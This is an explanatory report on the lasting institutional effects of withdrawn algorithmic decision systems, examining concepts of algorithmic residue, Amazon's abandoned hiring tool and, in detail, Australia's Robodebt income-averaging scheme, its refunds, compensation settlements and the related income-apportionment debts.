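# What persists in institutions after an algorithmic decision system is withdrawn

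## What can remain after an algorithmic decision system is withdrawn?

An algorithmic decision system is software, or a fixed formula, that makes or strongly shapes official decisions about people. Public bodies use such systems to look for benefit fraud, allocate home care, grade exams and direct police patrols, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Withdrawal is the end of a system's official use. It stops new decisions, but it does not by itself cancel a debt the system raised, remove a risk score from a file or bring back the staff who used to do the work by hand. Residue is anything a system created or changed in an institution that still has an effect after withdrawal.

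Four cases illustrate the range. Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied on income averaging, in which officials estimated a person's earnings for each fortnight by spreading their annual or part-year income evenly across fortnights. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the scheme ran from a pilot in April 2015 until November 2019, when the government stopped treating averaging as a sufficient basis for a debt.

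SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a legal instrument that the Dutch government used from 2014 to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court ended its use on 5 February 2020, ruling that the law behind it violated the right to private life (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

In 2020, when the pandemic had closed exam halls, British exam boards used a formula known as the A-level algorithm to adjust teachers' assessments of their pupils using each school's past results. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the boards issued the adjusted grades that August and dropped them within days, after protests in many countries.

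Predictive policing tools forecast where crime will occur or who is likely to be involved in it. The Los Angeles police used one called LASER from 2011 to 2018 and another, PredPol, until 2020, according to *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022).

How a system ends affects what stays behind. A court can strike down the legal basis, as in the SyRI case, where the ruling concerned legislation and left open what should happen to anything the system had already produced. Public protest can force a political reversal much faster. The exam board Cambridge International published its A-level grades on 11 August and rescinded them on the 17th. More often, the owner decides to stop using the system, as in most of the cases collected in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024).

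Other systems are withdrawn because a contract lapses or the buyer cancels it, and the vendor may keep selling the same product elsewhere. After Palo Alto, California, dropped PredPol, the company still had contracts with dozens of other US cities. Replacing a system is less clearly a withdrawal. The health-software company Epic rebuilt its sepsis prediction model with different inputs and a different target. Johnson and colleagues class this as a repair rather than an abandonment, but alerts from the old version could remain in patients' records either way. Bans can still allow development to continue, since every relevant policy that Johnson and colleagues found prohibited the use of a technology but not its development.

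### Kinds of residue

Most obviously, past decisions can stay in force. Oregon's human services department stopped using an algorithm to screen child-welfare calls but, as far as Johnson and colleagues could establish, did not reopen the investigations it had closed.

Data and labels (scores, flags or categories attached to a person's record) can also outlive a system. Later staff and software may treat them as plain facts and use them for decisions they weren't made for. Ehsan and colleagues cite the example of Facebook, which gave up its facial recognition system but kept using models trained on the same data elsewhere in the company.

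A procedure may survive because nobody thinks of it as part of the software. The A-level formula required teachers to rank their pupils from best to worst, with no ties. The grades teachers had given with that ranking in mind still stood after the formula was withdrawn. Norms and expectations are the hardest to identify. Students in Bangladesh whose A-level grades rose in the revision still told interviewers they felt a deep sense of injustice.

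Residue need not be harmful. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's welfare payments, reports that the government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, fully or in principle, and that the agency will carry out those addressed to it. New checks of this sort exist because the scheme failed, and an institution that wiped away every trace of a withdrawn system would lose them too. (Accepting a recommendation and changing a practice are of course different things.)

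### The algorithmic imprint

Ehsan and colleagues coined the term algorithmic imprint for effects of an algorithm that continue after its removal. They compare it to a palimpsest, a page on which traces of an older text show through the newer one. They describe the imprint at three levels. The infrastructural level consists of the data practices that make an algorithm possible, such as the school records and rankings that teachers had to assemble in 2020. The social level consists of changed relations between people. On results day, for example, students turned on their own teachers because they could not reach the exam boards. The individual level covers how people make sense of what happened to them, including the psychological harm.

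The idea depends on what counts as part of the system. If the A-level algorithm was just the statistical adjustment, the boards removed it completely. Ehsan and colleagues also include the work and records that the adjustment needed to run. The grading process had three elements: a teacher's estimated grade, the forced ranking, and the adjustment computed from both together with school-level history. The boards removed the adjustment and fell back on the estimated grades without grading the pupils again. On this wider definition, much of the system was still in place, since the need to rank had already influenced the estimates.

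This wider boundary makes the concept useful because investigators who adopt it also examine forms, deadlines and habits that a code review would miss. But Ehsan and colleagues also include conditions that preceded the algorithm, and even treat the lockdowns as the source of the imprint's preconditions. Someone deciding what an exam board should repair needs to know more precisely which of these things the algorithm caused.

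### Six kinds of AI debris

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a later proposal meant for auditors, defines debris as the institutional, social and technical remnants of an AI system that continue to influence decisions, legitimacy or what the organisation can do after active use ends. Frimpong distinguishes debris from technical debt, which consists of programming shortcuts that make software harder to maintain later. Engineers can fix technical debt while a system is running, but debris remains when the organisation no longer has the system. The paper identifies six kinds of debris, each with a question that evidence could in principle answer.

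| Kind of debris | What persists | Identifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the institution | Do outsiders remain sceptical of it, whether or not the system affected them personally? |
| Accountability | Repair work that nobody owns | Can the institution name who is responsible for remediation today? |
| Capability | Lost skill and tacit knowledge | Could staff do the earlier task competently today without the system? |
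| Data | Contaminated or mislabelled records | Do current records still contain classifications that the system produced? |
| Procedural | Steps built around the system's outputs | Does the workflow still assume that those outputs exist? |
| Equity | Unremedied harm to identifiable people | Are specific people or groups still bearing harm from past decisions? |

Several kinds of debris are easy to confuse. Legitimacy debris is diffuse and concerns reputation, while equity debris falls on identifiable people. Capability debris concerns whether anyone can still do the job well, and procedural debris concerns which steps people follow, regardless of who they are. An office could fully restore its old procedure and find that no one remembers how to exercise the judgment it requires. Frimpong allows an observation to belong to more than one kind and asks the evaluator to choose a primary one.

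The questions suit simple formulas as well as machine learning, so they can be applied to Robodebt, whose averaging was arithmetic. But the typology is a conceptual proposal. Frimpong illustrates it with two cases, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and leaves an index for scoring debris across systems to future work. Frimpong does not report how often each kind of debris occurs, or test whether separate auditors would reach the same answers about the same institution. The typology comes with a shutdown checklist.

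Most of these questions establish only that something is present now, not that the system put it there. If staff cannot assess a claim competently without the software, perhaps the software eroded their skill, or perhaps the agency never trained them. Public distrust of a tax office may be older than any algorithm the office has used. Each supposed residue therefore needs a second test of whether the system created it, changed it, or merely used what was already there. The system created the forced ranking of A-level pupils because the formula could not run without it. It changed teachers' estimated grades, which were an existing kind of judgment. Bangladeshi teachers already had a habit of marking mock exams harshly to make pupils work harder, and the process simply incorporated it. Only things that a system created or changed count as its residue, though an institution may have good reason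 to deal with the rest.

### What the surveys of withdrawn systems cover

Two surveys have tried to gather many cases of withdrawal. Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group working with the foundation Carnegie UK, found 61 systems that government bodies had cancelled or paused. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 systems that critics had called on their owners to abandon, and found that owners or authorities had abandoned 24 of them. Both groups mainly studied why systems end and gave less attention to what happens afterwards.

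Redden and colleagues researched cancelled systems in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe between February and September 2020. They asked researchers and civil society organisations in those countries which systems they knew of, and ran keyword searches through media reports, government documents and institutional websites. They wrote detailed case studies of 12 of the systems, with 23 interviews in total. They accept that their list may be incomplete, and say they partly wanted to learn what was easily accessible in the public domain.

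The total of 61 includes 18 pre-emptive bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition. Another three systems never got beyond development or investigation, and nine ended after a pilot. Agencies dropped the other 31 after implementing or using them, and these are the most likely to have left past decisions, labels or altered routines. Redden and colleagues warn that some of the police forces subject to bans may have tried facial recognition through an outside supplier before the ban. Critical or investigative media coverage figured in 17 of the 31 cancellations after use.

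Johnson and colleagues began with cases they knew from research articles and reading lists. They then reviewed every incident posted before January 2024 in three public databases of algorithmic harm, consulted academics and an advocacy group that opposes surveillance technology, and searched separately for cases outside the United States and Europe. They selected 40 cases, aiming for a range of domains and enough public information to build a timeline, and stopped when new cases yielded no new themes. When several cases came from the same domain, they chose the best documented one.

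Johnson and colleagues count a product sold to many customers as one system, and they treat it as abandoned if a single customer has dropped it. PredPol is therefore among the 24, even though other police departments were still using it. The researchers define abandonment as a decision to stop because of harm or potential harm, so the study would exclude a tool that a council dropped to save money.

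Both samples lean towards publicised cases. A system could enter the 61 only if an expert had heard of it or a search engine could find it. To enter the 40, it also needed a public campaign and extensive source material. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. It compares 91 abandoned systems from one of the databases that Johnson and colleagues used with answers from practitioners who build or manage AI systems. In the public database, 85 percent of the systems had been abandoned after deployment, and ethical concerns contributed in 81 of the 91 cases. The practitioners described 12 abandoned projects, nine of which had stopped between framing the problem and evaluating the model. They mostly gave reasons such as technical difficulty, cost and changes in the organisation.

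The practitioner survey had only 28 usable responses, all from volunteers, so it cannot show what share of all withdrawals is quiet. It does show that quiet withdrawals exist and differ from publicized ones. Because the lists favor publicized cases, they could make residue seem either more or less common than it is. Publicity brings pressure for redress (correction, repayment or compensation for the people harmed), so well-known cases may make institutions look more thorough than they usually are. But publicity also tends to follow severe harm, which leaves more to clean up. These lists therefore cannot be used to estimate a rate of residue.

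### Amazon's hiring tool

Even when the withdrawal of a system is famous, there can be almost no record of what followed. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the standard source on Amazon's hiring tool, is a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built programs to find job candidates and score them from one to five stars. The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and each model recognised about 50,000 terms from past résumés.

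Amazon trained the models on ten years of résumés it had received, most of them from men. The models gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's" and to graduates of two women's colleges, and higher scores to résumés with verbs such as "executed", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. By 2015 Amazon knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Its engineers edited out those particular terms, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results close to random. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

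Dastin reports that Amazon kept a much reduced version of the engine for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, and formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, with attention to diversity. The reduced engine is a documented remnant, and apparently a harmless one. The tool's effect on recruiters is less clear. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Frimpong's typology would predict some change in recruiters' idea of a good engineer after months of seeing star ratings, but Frimpong states that any such claim about Amazon is an inference from general mechanisms, since no independent audit took place and no internal review has become public.

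Amazon either returned to the aim of automating recruitment or never gave it up. ERE (2022), a recruiting trade site, reported on a leaked memo about Automated Applicant Evaluation, an Amazon technology begun years earlier. In April 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, started offering other employers a preview of software that interviews candidates by voice and scores them. *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (AWS, 2026) credits "decades of Amazon's hiring science". TechTarget reports that AWS based the product on Amazon's own AI hiring systems. Amazon says it monitors its recruiting tools for comparable outcomes across gender and race, which could be a lesson from the failed project.

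None of these accounts connects the later products, or the monitoring, to the 2014 tool. Amazon's return to automating hiring does not prove that anything persisted, because the company had that aim before it built the first tool, and the imbalance in its résumés was older still.

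## What outlived Robodebt's income averaging?

Robodebt left a much fuller record than Amazon's hiring tool, because an ombudsman, a royal commission, an anti-corruption body and the Federal Court have all examined it. Officials had also been doing its central calculation by hand long before the scheme automated it. That makes it possible to separate what the scheme created from what it took over.

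### How the scheme turned tax records into debts

Under Australian social security law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight, but the Australian Taxation Office assesses income by the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt compared the two. The department since renamed Services Australia took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over fortnights, and compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they failed to, it demanded that they repay the amount it calculated they had been overpaid.

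From September 2016 software did most of this. The department wrote to people about the discrepancy and directed them to an online form, where they had to check, correct or confirm their past income. According to Michael Manthorpe (2021), in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, a person who supplied nothing received a debt calculated from averages alone. A person who found payslips for some fortnights had averages applied to the others, so many debts were only partly averaged. (Manthorpe was then the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.) The government then collected the money by cutting later benefits, keeping tax refunds or recovering it from bank accounts, as Justice Beach (2026) recounts in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court's judgment on compensation.

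The scheme could run without the software. In an interim stage that began in July 2015, staff manually worked through about 100,000 discrepancies using the method that the online system later automated. According to Beach, over the scheme's life the government asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

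In 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal sent to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. The Ombudsman's office investigated in 2017 and concluded that the system complied with law and policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that an official intentionally misled the office during that investigation. The government gave up averaging only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it did not comply with social security law.

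### Why averaging produced false debts

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. For simplicity, assume that the first A$150 of income in a fortnight doesn't affect the benefit (the free area) and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents (the taper).

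| Part of the year | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Correct benefit reduction | Reduction using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work, no benefit | A$1,000 | A$500 | None (no benefit paid) | None (no benefit paid) |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$500 | A$0 | A$175 |

Averaging spreads A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, or A$500 each. For each fortnight on benefit, the calculated debt is (A$500 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$175. Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$2,275, although the recipient owes nothing.

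A man who did earn A$500 every fortnight of the year, and hid it while he was on benefit for the same 13 fortnights, would also have an annual total of A$13,000, but he would owe A$2,275. The annual total cannot distinguish him from the woman. It can justify a closer look at a case, but establishing a debt requires evidence of when the person earned the money.

Employment dates sometimes helped. The agency told people that if tax records showed five months of work, it would average the income over those five months. If the woman's employer had reported the correct end date, her income would have been averaged only over the period when she was working, and the false debt would not have arisen. But dates could not help someone who worked irregular shifts throughout the year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, which summarises expert evidence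 to the royal commission, points out that assuming stable earnings also suited students badly, since the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The person with the least information had to correct the error. According to the Cessnock Advertiser's *Land of no fair go*, a man the Ombudsman's office called Mr S received a letter in October 2016 about an alleged debt of A$3,777 from 2011. He had worked as a casual security guard and received unemployment benefit when there was no work. Like many others, he did not realise that averaging could have inflated the debt, so he had no particular reason to look for five-year-old payslips.

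### Finding the averaged debts

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that Services Australia would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data without other evidence. Eight days later, in a case brought by Ms Amato, the Federal Court declared by consent that averaged data could not establish her debt. The agency undertook to contact people whose debts were based only on averaging and to freeze their repayments while it reassessed the debts.

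The agency did not know whose earnings had been averaged, because its records contained the averaged figures but no marker of how staff or software had arrived at them. Frimpong tests for data debris by looking for leftover classifications. Here the figures had survived without any classification, which made them hard to remove.

Staff had to examine the debts individually. They sorted them by whether they were based wholly on averaging, partly on averaging, on other evidence, or on averaged figures that the person had supposedly agreed to. Averaging can be recognised because it produces identical consecutive earnings, while real casual earnings rarely repeat to the dollar. Staff began with debts where at least 90 percent of the period showed this pattern, then moved to those where it was weaker.

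In February 2020 the agency widened the search for averaged debts to include those raised between July 2015 and the launch of the online portal, and others that its systems had failed to capture. This added more than 97,000 debts, some of which would have been missed by a search limited to the online system. By August 2020 the count had reached 525,648 averaged debts, about 70 percent of all debts raised under the program, excluding those the agency had already cancelled or waived.

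The agency acknowledged that some records lacked the information needed to determine how a debt had arisen. In June 2020 it estimated that the refund process might miss between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts. By October it had found 11 eligible debts that the search had missed and another 102 that staff had wrongly classed as not averaged. Those 113 cases do not show that the estimate was too high. Manthorpe could not establish how the agency had made the estimate, or whether it had found the 113 cases through internal checks or complaints from the people affected. The accounting firm KPMG, which the agency hired to review the process, considered the process reasonable given the limits of the technology and data, but noted that the agency had accepted a high remaining risk of error.

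The clean-up also repeated part of the original fault. Staff entered a category for each debt but did not have to record the evidence for it, so if someone disputed the result, its basis would again be hard to reconstruct.

### Why collection continued

The agency kept collecting each debt until staff had categorised it. It had assessed 96 percent of the debts by the end of February 2020, so for most people collection continued for at most a little over three months. During that time, the agency knew many of the debts it was collecting probably had no legal basis.

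Services Australia gave two reasons for not freezing every Robodebt at once. When a person with several debts made a repayment, the system spread it across them according to an internal order of priority, rather than assigning it to a particular debt. The agency said a mass freeze would therefore also have frozen unrelated debts owed by the same people, so it froze Robodebts manually, person by person. It also feared confusion if it paused debts that later turned out to be valid and then had to resume collecting them.

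Manthorpe accepted that the sorting probably could not have gone faster without markers on the records, but not that collection had to continue in the meantime. The agency had paused debts broadly before, for people in areas hit by natural disasters, and it did so nationally in April 2020 because of the pandemic. He thought that temporarily pausing a valid debt did much less harm than collecting an invalid one, and that clear communication could have dealt with any confusion. He added that if the agency wanted to pause debts selectively, it should design its systems to allow this.

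His argument is persuasive on the cost of delay, but the technical explanation still matters because the repayment system could undo a freeze even after staff had applied one. One person had a frozen Robodebt and a second, unrelated debt that the agency was recovering from their benefit. When that debt was paid off, the system automatically put the rest of the deduction towards the frozen one.

People with frozen debts also could not get an advance on their benefit, because the law bars advances to anyone who owes a recoverable debt to the Commonwealth and a freeze did not change that. Another person with a job offer asked repeatedly for an advance to buy petrol to get to work. Staff refused each time because of a debt that was later found to be based on income averaging and that the agency eventually refunded. Manthorpe thought the agency's suggested alternatives, such as repaying the debt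 in full, were poor substitutes for many people.

In September 2020 the agency identified 5,833 people who were still paying averaged debts through direct debit, credit card or bill payment arrangements they had set up themselves. The agency could not cancel these arrangements, which in Manthorpe's view made it more urgent to tell people they could stop paying. In the six months after the November 2019 announcement, it had put only a short message on its website and had not contacted people directly about what it was doing, citing the class action as a reason for caution.

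The agency kept collecting a debt where it saw clear evidence that the person had agreed that the averages reflected their earnings. But a person could confirm that an annual total was right without understanding that the agency would spread it over fortnights, or could agree because they feared a penalty. In May 2020, the government accepted that these debts should also qualify for refunds.

### Averaging before Robodebt

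Income averaging long predated the scheme. The agency told the Ombudsman's office that it had used the method since the early 1980s, and the head of the Department of Social Services told a Senate committee that her staff had found evidence of it from the 1990s. A check of earlier compliance work found that 17 percent of the cases sampled from 2009, and 24 percent of those from 2011, had led to debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

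These figures show that the algorithm did not create averaging. They are weaker evidence of how common averaging had been, since the agency did not explain to Manthorpe how it drew the sample. They also cannot be compared directly with the 70 percent found under Robodebt, because they are shares of compliance cases and the 70 percent is a share of debts.

Before 2015, staff investigated about 20,000 high-risk files a year. They asked the person for details, could use legal powers to demand records from employers, and averaged income only as a last resort. Under Robodebt, the agency set out to review every discrepancy since the 2010–11 tax year. In most cases it stopped using its powers to obtain records and left the individual to explain the difference. If the person did not, it averaged their income. Robodebt removed most of the work that had kept averaging rare, and the number of averaged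 debts rose with the number of cases.

The refunds announced in May 2020 covered only debts raised from 1 July 2015, so a person whose debt was calculated the same way in 2011 got no automatic refund. Manthorpe recommended that whenever someone asked for a review of an older debt, the agency should check for averaging and cancel any part of the debt based on it alone. The agency accepted, but the remedy depends on people knowing that averaging might have affected them and asking for a review.

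### What else carried on

The exchange of tax data that the scheme used also outlasted it. The agency had begun matching records by tax file number in 1991 and comparing benefit reports with employers' pay data in 2004, before the scheme existed. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended legal advice on whether the exchanges then operating were lawful. Matching is still worth keeping, since a discrepancy can be a fair reason to ask a question.

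The last version of the scheme's online system, Check and Update Past Income, was still operating in April 2021. A tool that the agency had introduced in February 2017 for people who could not find their payslips was also still in use. Benefits depend on income before tax, but bank statements show pay after tax, so the tool estimated the tax deducted. It treated people above the tax-free threshold as having paid tax evenly across the period. It also did not account for wages paid in a later fortnight than they were earned, or for deposits that included reimbursed expenses.

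The tool is a clearer case of residue than averaging itself, because the agency built it during Robodebt to fix one of the scheme's problems. Its errors would normally be smaller than those from averaging, since it used actual deposits. Manthorpe still recommended that the agency rely on the tool's figures without other evidence only if the person expressly confirmed them. The agency accepted the recommendation and said it did not intend to raise future debts from bank statements alone.

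Unfinished reviews also outlived averaging. About 240,000 were open when the government dropped the method, and 199,065 remained open in September 2020. The agency had warned the people under review that it might average their income if they did not supply details, and that they might repay more than they needed to if they did not respond. Manthorpe was concerned that these warnings could still influence people's answers, even though the agency could no longer act on them. He asked the agency to correct the warnings in writing wherever it continued a review.

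Ending averaging also blocked some appeals. The agency often had a specialist recheck a disputed debt before it went to a formal review officer, whose decision the person needed before going to the independent tribunal. Without averaging, specialists sometimes lacked enough evidence to finish the check and were instructed to put the case on hold, which could leave the person with a debt that averaging had produced. Manthorpe recommended that staff decide such cases on whatever other evidence they had, and the agency agreed.

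The agency's debt collection process outlasted income averaging, and people with valid debts still faced it. Debt recovery across the agency resumed in February 2021, after the pandemic pause, and the agency used private debt collectors until April 2023, more than three years after it gave up averaging. This does not show that it was still pursuing averaged debts, because it had many other debts to collect and the refunds had by then cancelled most of the averaged ones.

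### From refunds to compensation

The government announced on 29 May 2020 that it would refund repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and that the agency would reduce any unpaid balance to zero. Refunds covered each eligible debt in full, including interest and recovery fees. Current benefit recipients received the money automatically, while former recipients had to confirm their bank details first. By 3 September the agency had processed the cases of about 356,570 people and refunded about A$620.4 million, and it said the work was 86 percent complete.

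Some people fell outside this process because they had challenged their debts earlier. About 1,400 had appealed averaged debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the independent body that reviewed government decisions at the time. Under the agency's August 2020 guidance, anyone whose appeal had not fully succeeded would get no refund, because the agency could not alter a tribunal decision. A person who had appealed and lost was therefore worse off than one who had never appealed. Manthorpe objected to this on principle, and the agency later changed its guidance to send such cases to a specialist team. In early 2021 it was still seeking legal authority to pay these refunds.

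Even after refunding a debt, the agency could lawfully raise a new one for the same period using payslips or other evidence. Manthorpe asked it to warn people of this or to rule it out publicly. These were the only two of his nine recommendations that the agency "noted" rather than accepted.

Compensation came through a class action, which lawyers filed on the day of the November 2019 announcement. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million on 11 June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that this sum included legal costs and that the government paid it as interest on the money it had taken. The academic Roger Clarke puts the average at about A$280 a person. Press reports such as The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021) gave a figure of A$1.2 billion, but most of that appears to be refunds and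 cancelled debts.

Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that it was unlawful. The royal commission added to the evidence on that point by making public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not had in 2021. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the settlement so that they could claim misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

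The parties agreed to a new settlement after mediation, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. It will not take back the A$112 million from the earlier settlement. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses.

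| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| Debt wholly averaged, with some or all of it recovered | A$1,750 |
| Averaged debt later recalculated to less than the amount recovered | A$1,750 |
| Averaged debt later recalculated to at least the amount recovered | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
| Debt partly or wholly averaged, with nothing recovered | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
| Debt based on income details the person supplied after a Robodebt letter | Not eligible |

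Individual assessment can lead to a larger payment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, up to A$20,000 for certain other non-financial harm, and no cap on financial losses or aggravated damages. It is also the only route for a new group of claimants, those who developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result of the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

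People in the last row of the table received the same kind of letter as the others and may have searched for records just as anxiously, but their debts were based on information they had provided. The settlement treats the averaged calculation as the wrong that deserves payment, so this group receives nothing for the distress the letters caused.

SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants are to share the compensation. Beach also ordered A$35 million of it to go to the company that helped fund the litigation, along with some much smaller sums. That leaves roughly A$440 million, an average of about A$3,500 for each registered person if all of them prove eligible and the fund pays out in full. Any money left over returns to the government.

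The government asserted unlawful debts against 433,000 people, by Beach's figures, and fewer than a third of them registered as claimants. The 2020 refunds had gone to current recipients automatically, but this time the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who did not register would receive no compensation. The original deadline was 6 March 2026, and the court later admitted registrations made by 15 May. The low take-up does not show that the rest suffered no harm, because some people may have decided that A$1,000 was not worth the trouble of proving a loss, and others may never have seen the notice or may have wanted nothing more to do with the agency.

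Payment is still at an early stage. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, lists expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the start of individually assessed ones. The estimate at the approval hearing was that all assessed claims would be paid by the end of July 2028, which for the earliest debts is 13 years after the scheme began.

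Without a change in the law, income tests might have counted the compensation and reduced people's benefits. In September 2026 ministers promised to prevent this, in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income testing*. A bill covering part of that promise passed on 17 September and became law the next day, according to *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on OPAX, a site that tracks parliamentary business. According to the page's summary of the bill, the payments will not count in social security or veterans' income tests, and the government cannot claim them back under specified compensation-recovery rules.

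The income tax exemption was to follow separately, with legislation proposed before the end of the 2026–27 financial year. Services Australia already tells claimants they will not have to pay tax on the money. People on benefits do not have to report the payment as income, but they must still report changes in their bank balances and assets.

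## Did Australian agencies change how they automate decisions?

The refunds and settlements dealt with particular debts. It is harder to tell whether the working habits that produced those debts changed, because agencies don't record their habits. Two later episodes offer a partial test. In one, welfare officials had to deal with a second unlawful calculation that predated Robodebt. In the other, software kept cancelling benefits for more than two years after Parliament told officials to use their judgment first.

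### What the royal commission wanted changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that legal checking had continued to fail well after the scheme's launch. In 2018, for example, an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in a draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it in draft. The commission recommended better training and standards for government lawyers, and an end to leaving outside advice unfinished.

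The commission also criticised officials for ignoring warnings. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had been setting aside debts calculated by averaging income since 2017, but the government neither appealed against those decisions nor changed its method. The commission wanted a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raised wider legal problems.

The commission objected to the scheme placing the burden of proof on recipients, and recommended that people have a fair chance to dispute a debt before the agency collects it. It also wanted Parliament to restore the six-year limit on recovering old debts, which Parliament had abolished in 2016. For automated decisions in general, the commission proposed a common legal framework under which agencies would explain their systems in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules, and give people a clear route to a review.

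By late 2024 Services Australia reported that it had implemented 25 of the 26 recommendations addressed to it. Welfare advocates object that central protections, including the time limit, are still missing. Both can be right, because the agency counted only what it could do itself, and the time limit and the legal framework needed legislation.

The gaps remained in 2026. Services Australia (2026) was warning people that they might still have to repay one class of debts, relating to income earned before December 2020. Ministers had put the average age of those debts at 19 years, so a six-year limit would probably have prevented the government from recovering many of them.

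### How income apportionment worked

Those old debts came from a practice called income apportionment. Before 7 December 2020, the law counted wages in the benefit fortnight in which a person first earned, derived or received them. But pay periods often overlap two benefit fortnights, and many payslips give a total without showing which days the person worked. Services Australia then spread the total evenly across the payslip period. The current Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson (2023), explained in *Lessons in lawfulness* that the law allowed this for people with regular hours and pay, but not for people whose income varied.

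Anderson gives the example of a casual worker whose payslip shows A$1,400 for 14 days, seven in one benefit fortnight and seven in the next. She earned A$1,120 in the first fortnight and A$280 in the second. The table applies the simplified benefit rules used earlier for averaging, under which the first A$150 of income does not affect the benefit and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| | First fortnight | Second fortnight |
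|---|---|---|
| Income when earned | A$1,120 | A$280 |
| Income after apportionment | A$700 | A$700 |
| Correct benefit reduction | A$485 | A$65 |
| Reduction after apportionment | A$275 | A$275 |

If she was on benefit for both fortnights, the errors cancel out and she loses A$550 either way. Apportionment costs her an extra A$210 if her benefit began in the second fortnight, and gains her A$210 if it stopped after the first. The errors also don't cancel out when earnings in one fortnight fall below the free area or are high enough to wipe out that fortnight's benefit. Finding out whether a particular person lost money therefore requires detailed payroll records, which in many cases no longer exist.

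Averaging and apportionment both assume even earnings where nobody knows the real pattern. Anderson still considered them different, because apportionment spread income over a payslip period, typically a week to a month, rather than a year, and did not presume that a person owed money unless they could show otherwise. He was also satisfied that officials had genuinely misread the law, whereas the departments had started and continued Robodebt without legislative changes they knew it required.

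His distinction is right about motive, but an honest mistake could also do serious damage. In *Accountability in Action*, Anderson (2023) reported that two people convicted in cases involving apportionment were still serving custodial sentences in November 2023.

### From tribunal rulings to a retrospective law

The problem became public in October 2020, when Senator Rex Patrick questioned Services Australia about it at a parliamentary hearing. In February 2021 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal sent two debts back to the agency for recalculation. By then Parliament had changed the law for unrelated reasons, and the agency was counting wages in the fortnight the employer paid them, but the old debts remained.

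Between July and September 2021, Services Australia stopped assessing cases that apportionment might have affected. The agency and the Department of Social Services sought advice from several lawyers, who disagreed about how to recalculate the debts. Anderson thought the two agencies took an unreasonably long time to settle the first firm's advice. Meanwhile, his office was investigating complaints about slow reviews, but Services Australia did not tell it the cause of the delays until early 2023.

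At that point the agency had put about 13,000 requests for review on hold and had identified another 87,000 files that might become debts. By August 2023 the combined total was about 108,000. Two years later, according to the tax policy site Austaxpolicy, the government was talking about potentially millions of debts. The earlier figures count queued cases involving wages from before December 2020, some of which may not have involved apportionment, while the last is a rough estimate of debts over the practice's whole history. Three years after learning of the error, the agencies still could not say how many people it had affected.

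The agencies had also decided to recalculate an old debt only if the person asked for a review. Anderson thought this too inflexible. Recalculating more than 100,000 debts one by one would be slow, so he asked the agencies to consider waiving them on a large scale. He pointed out that a waiver alone would not help people who had already repaid their debts or had been underpaid.

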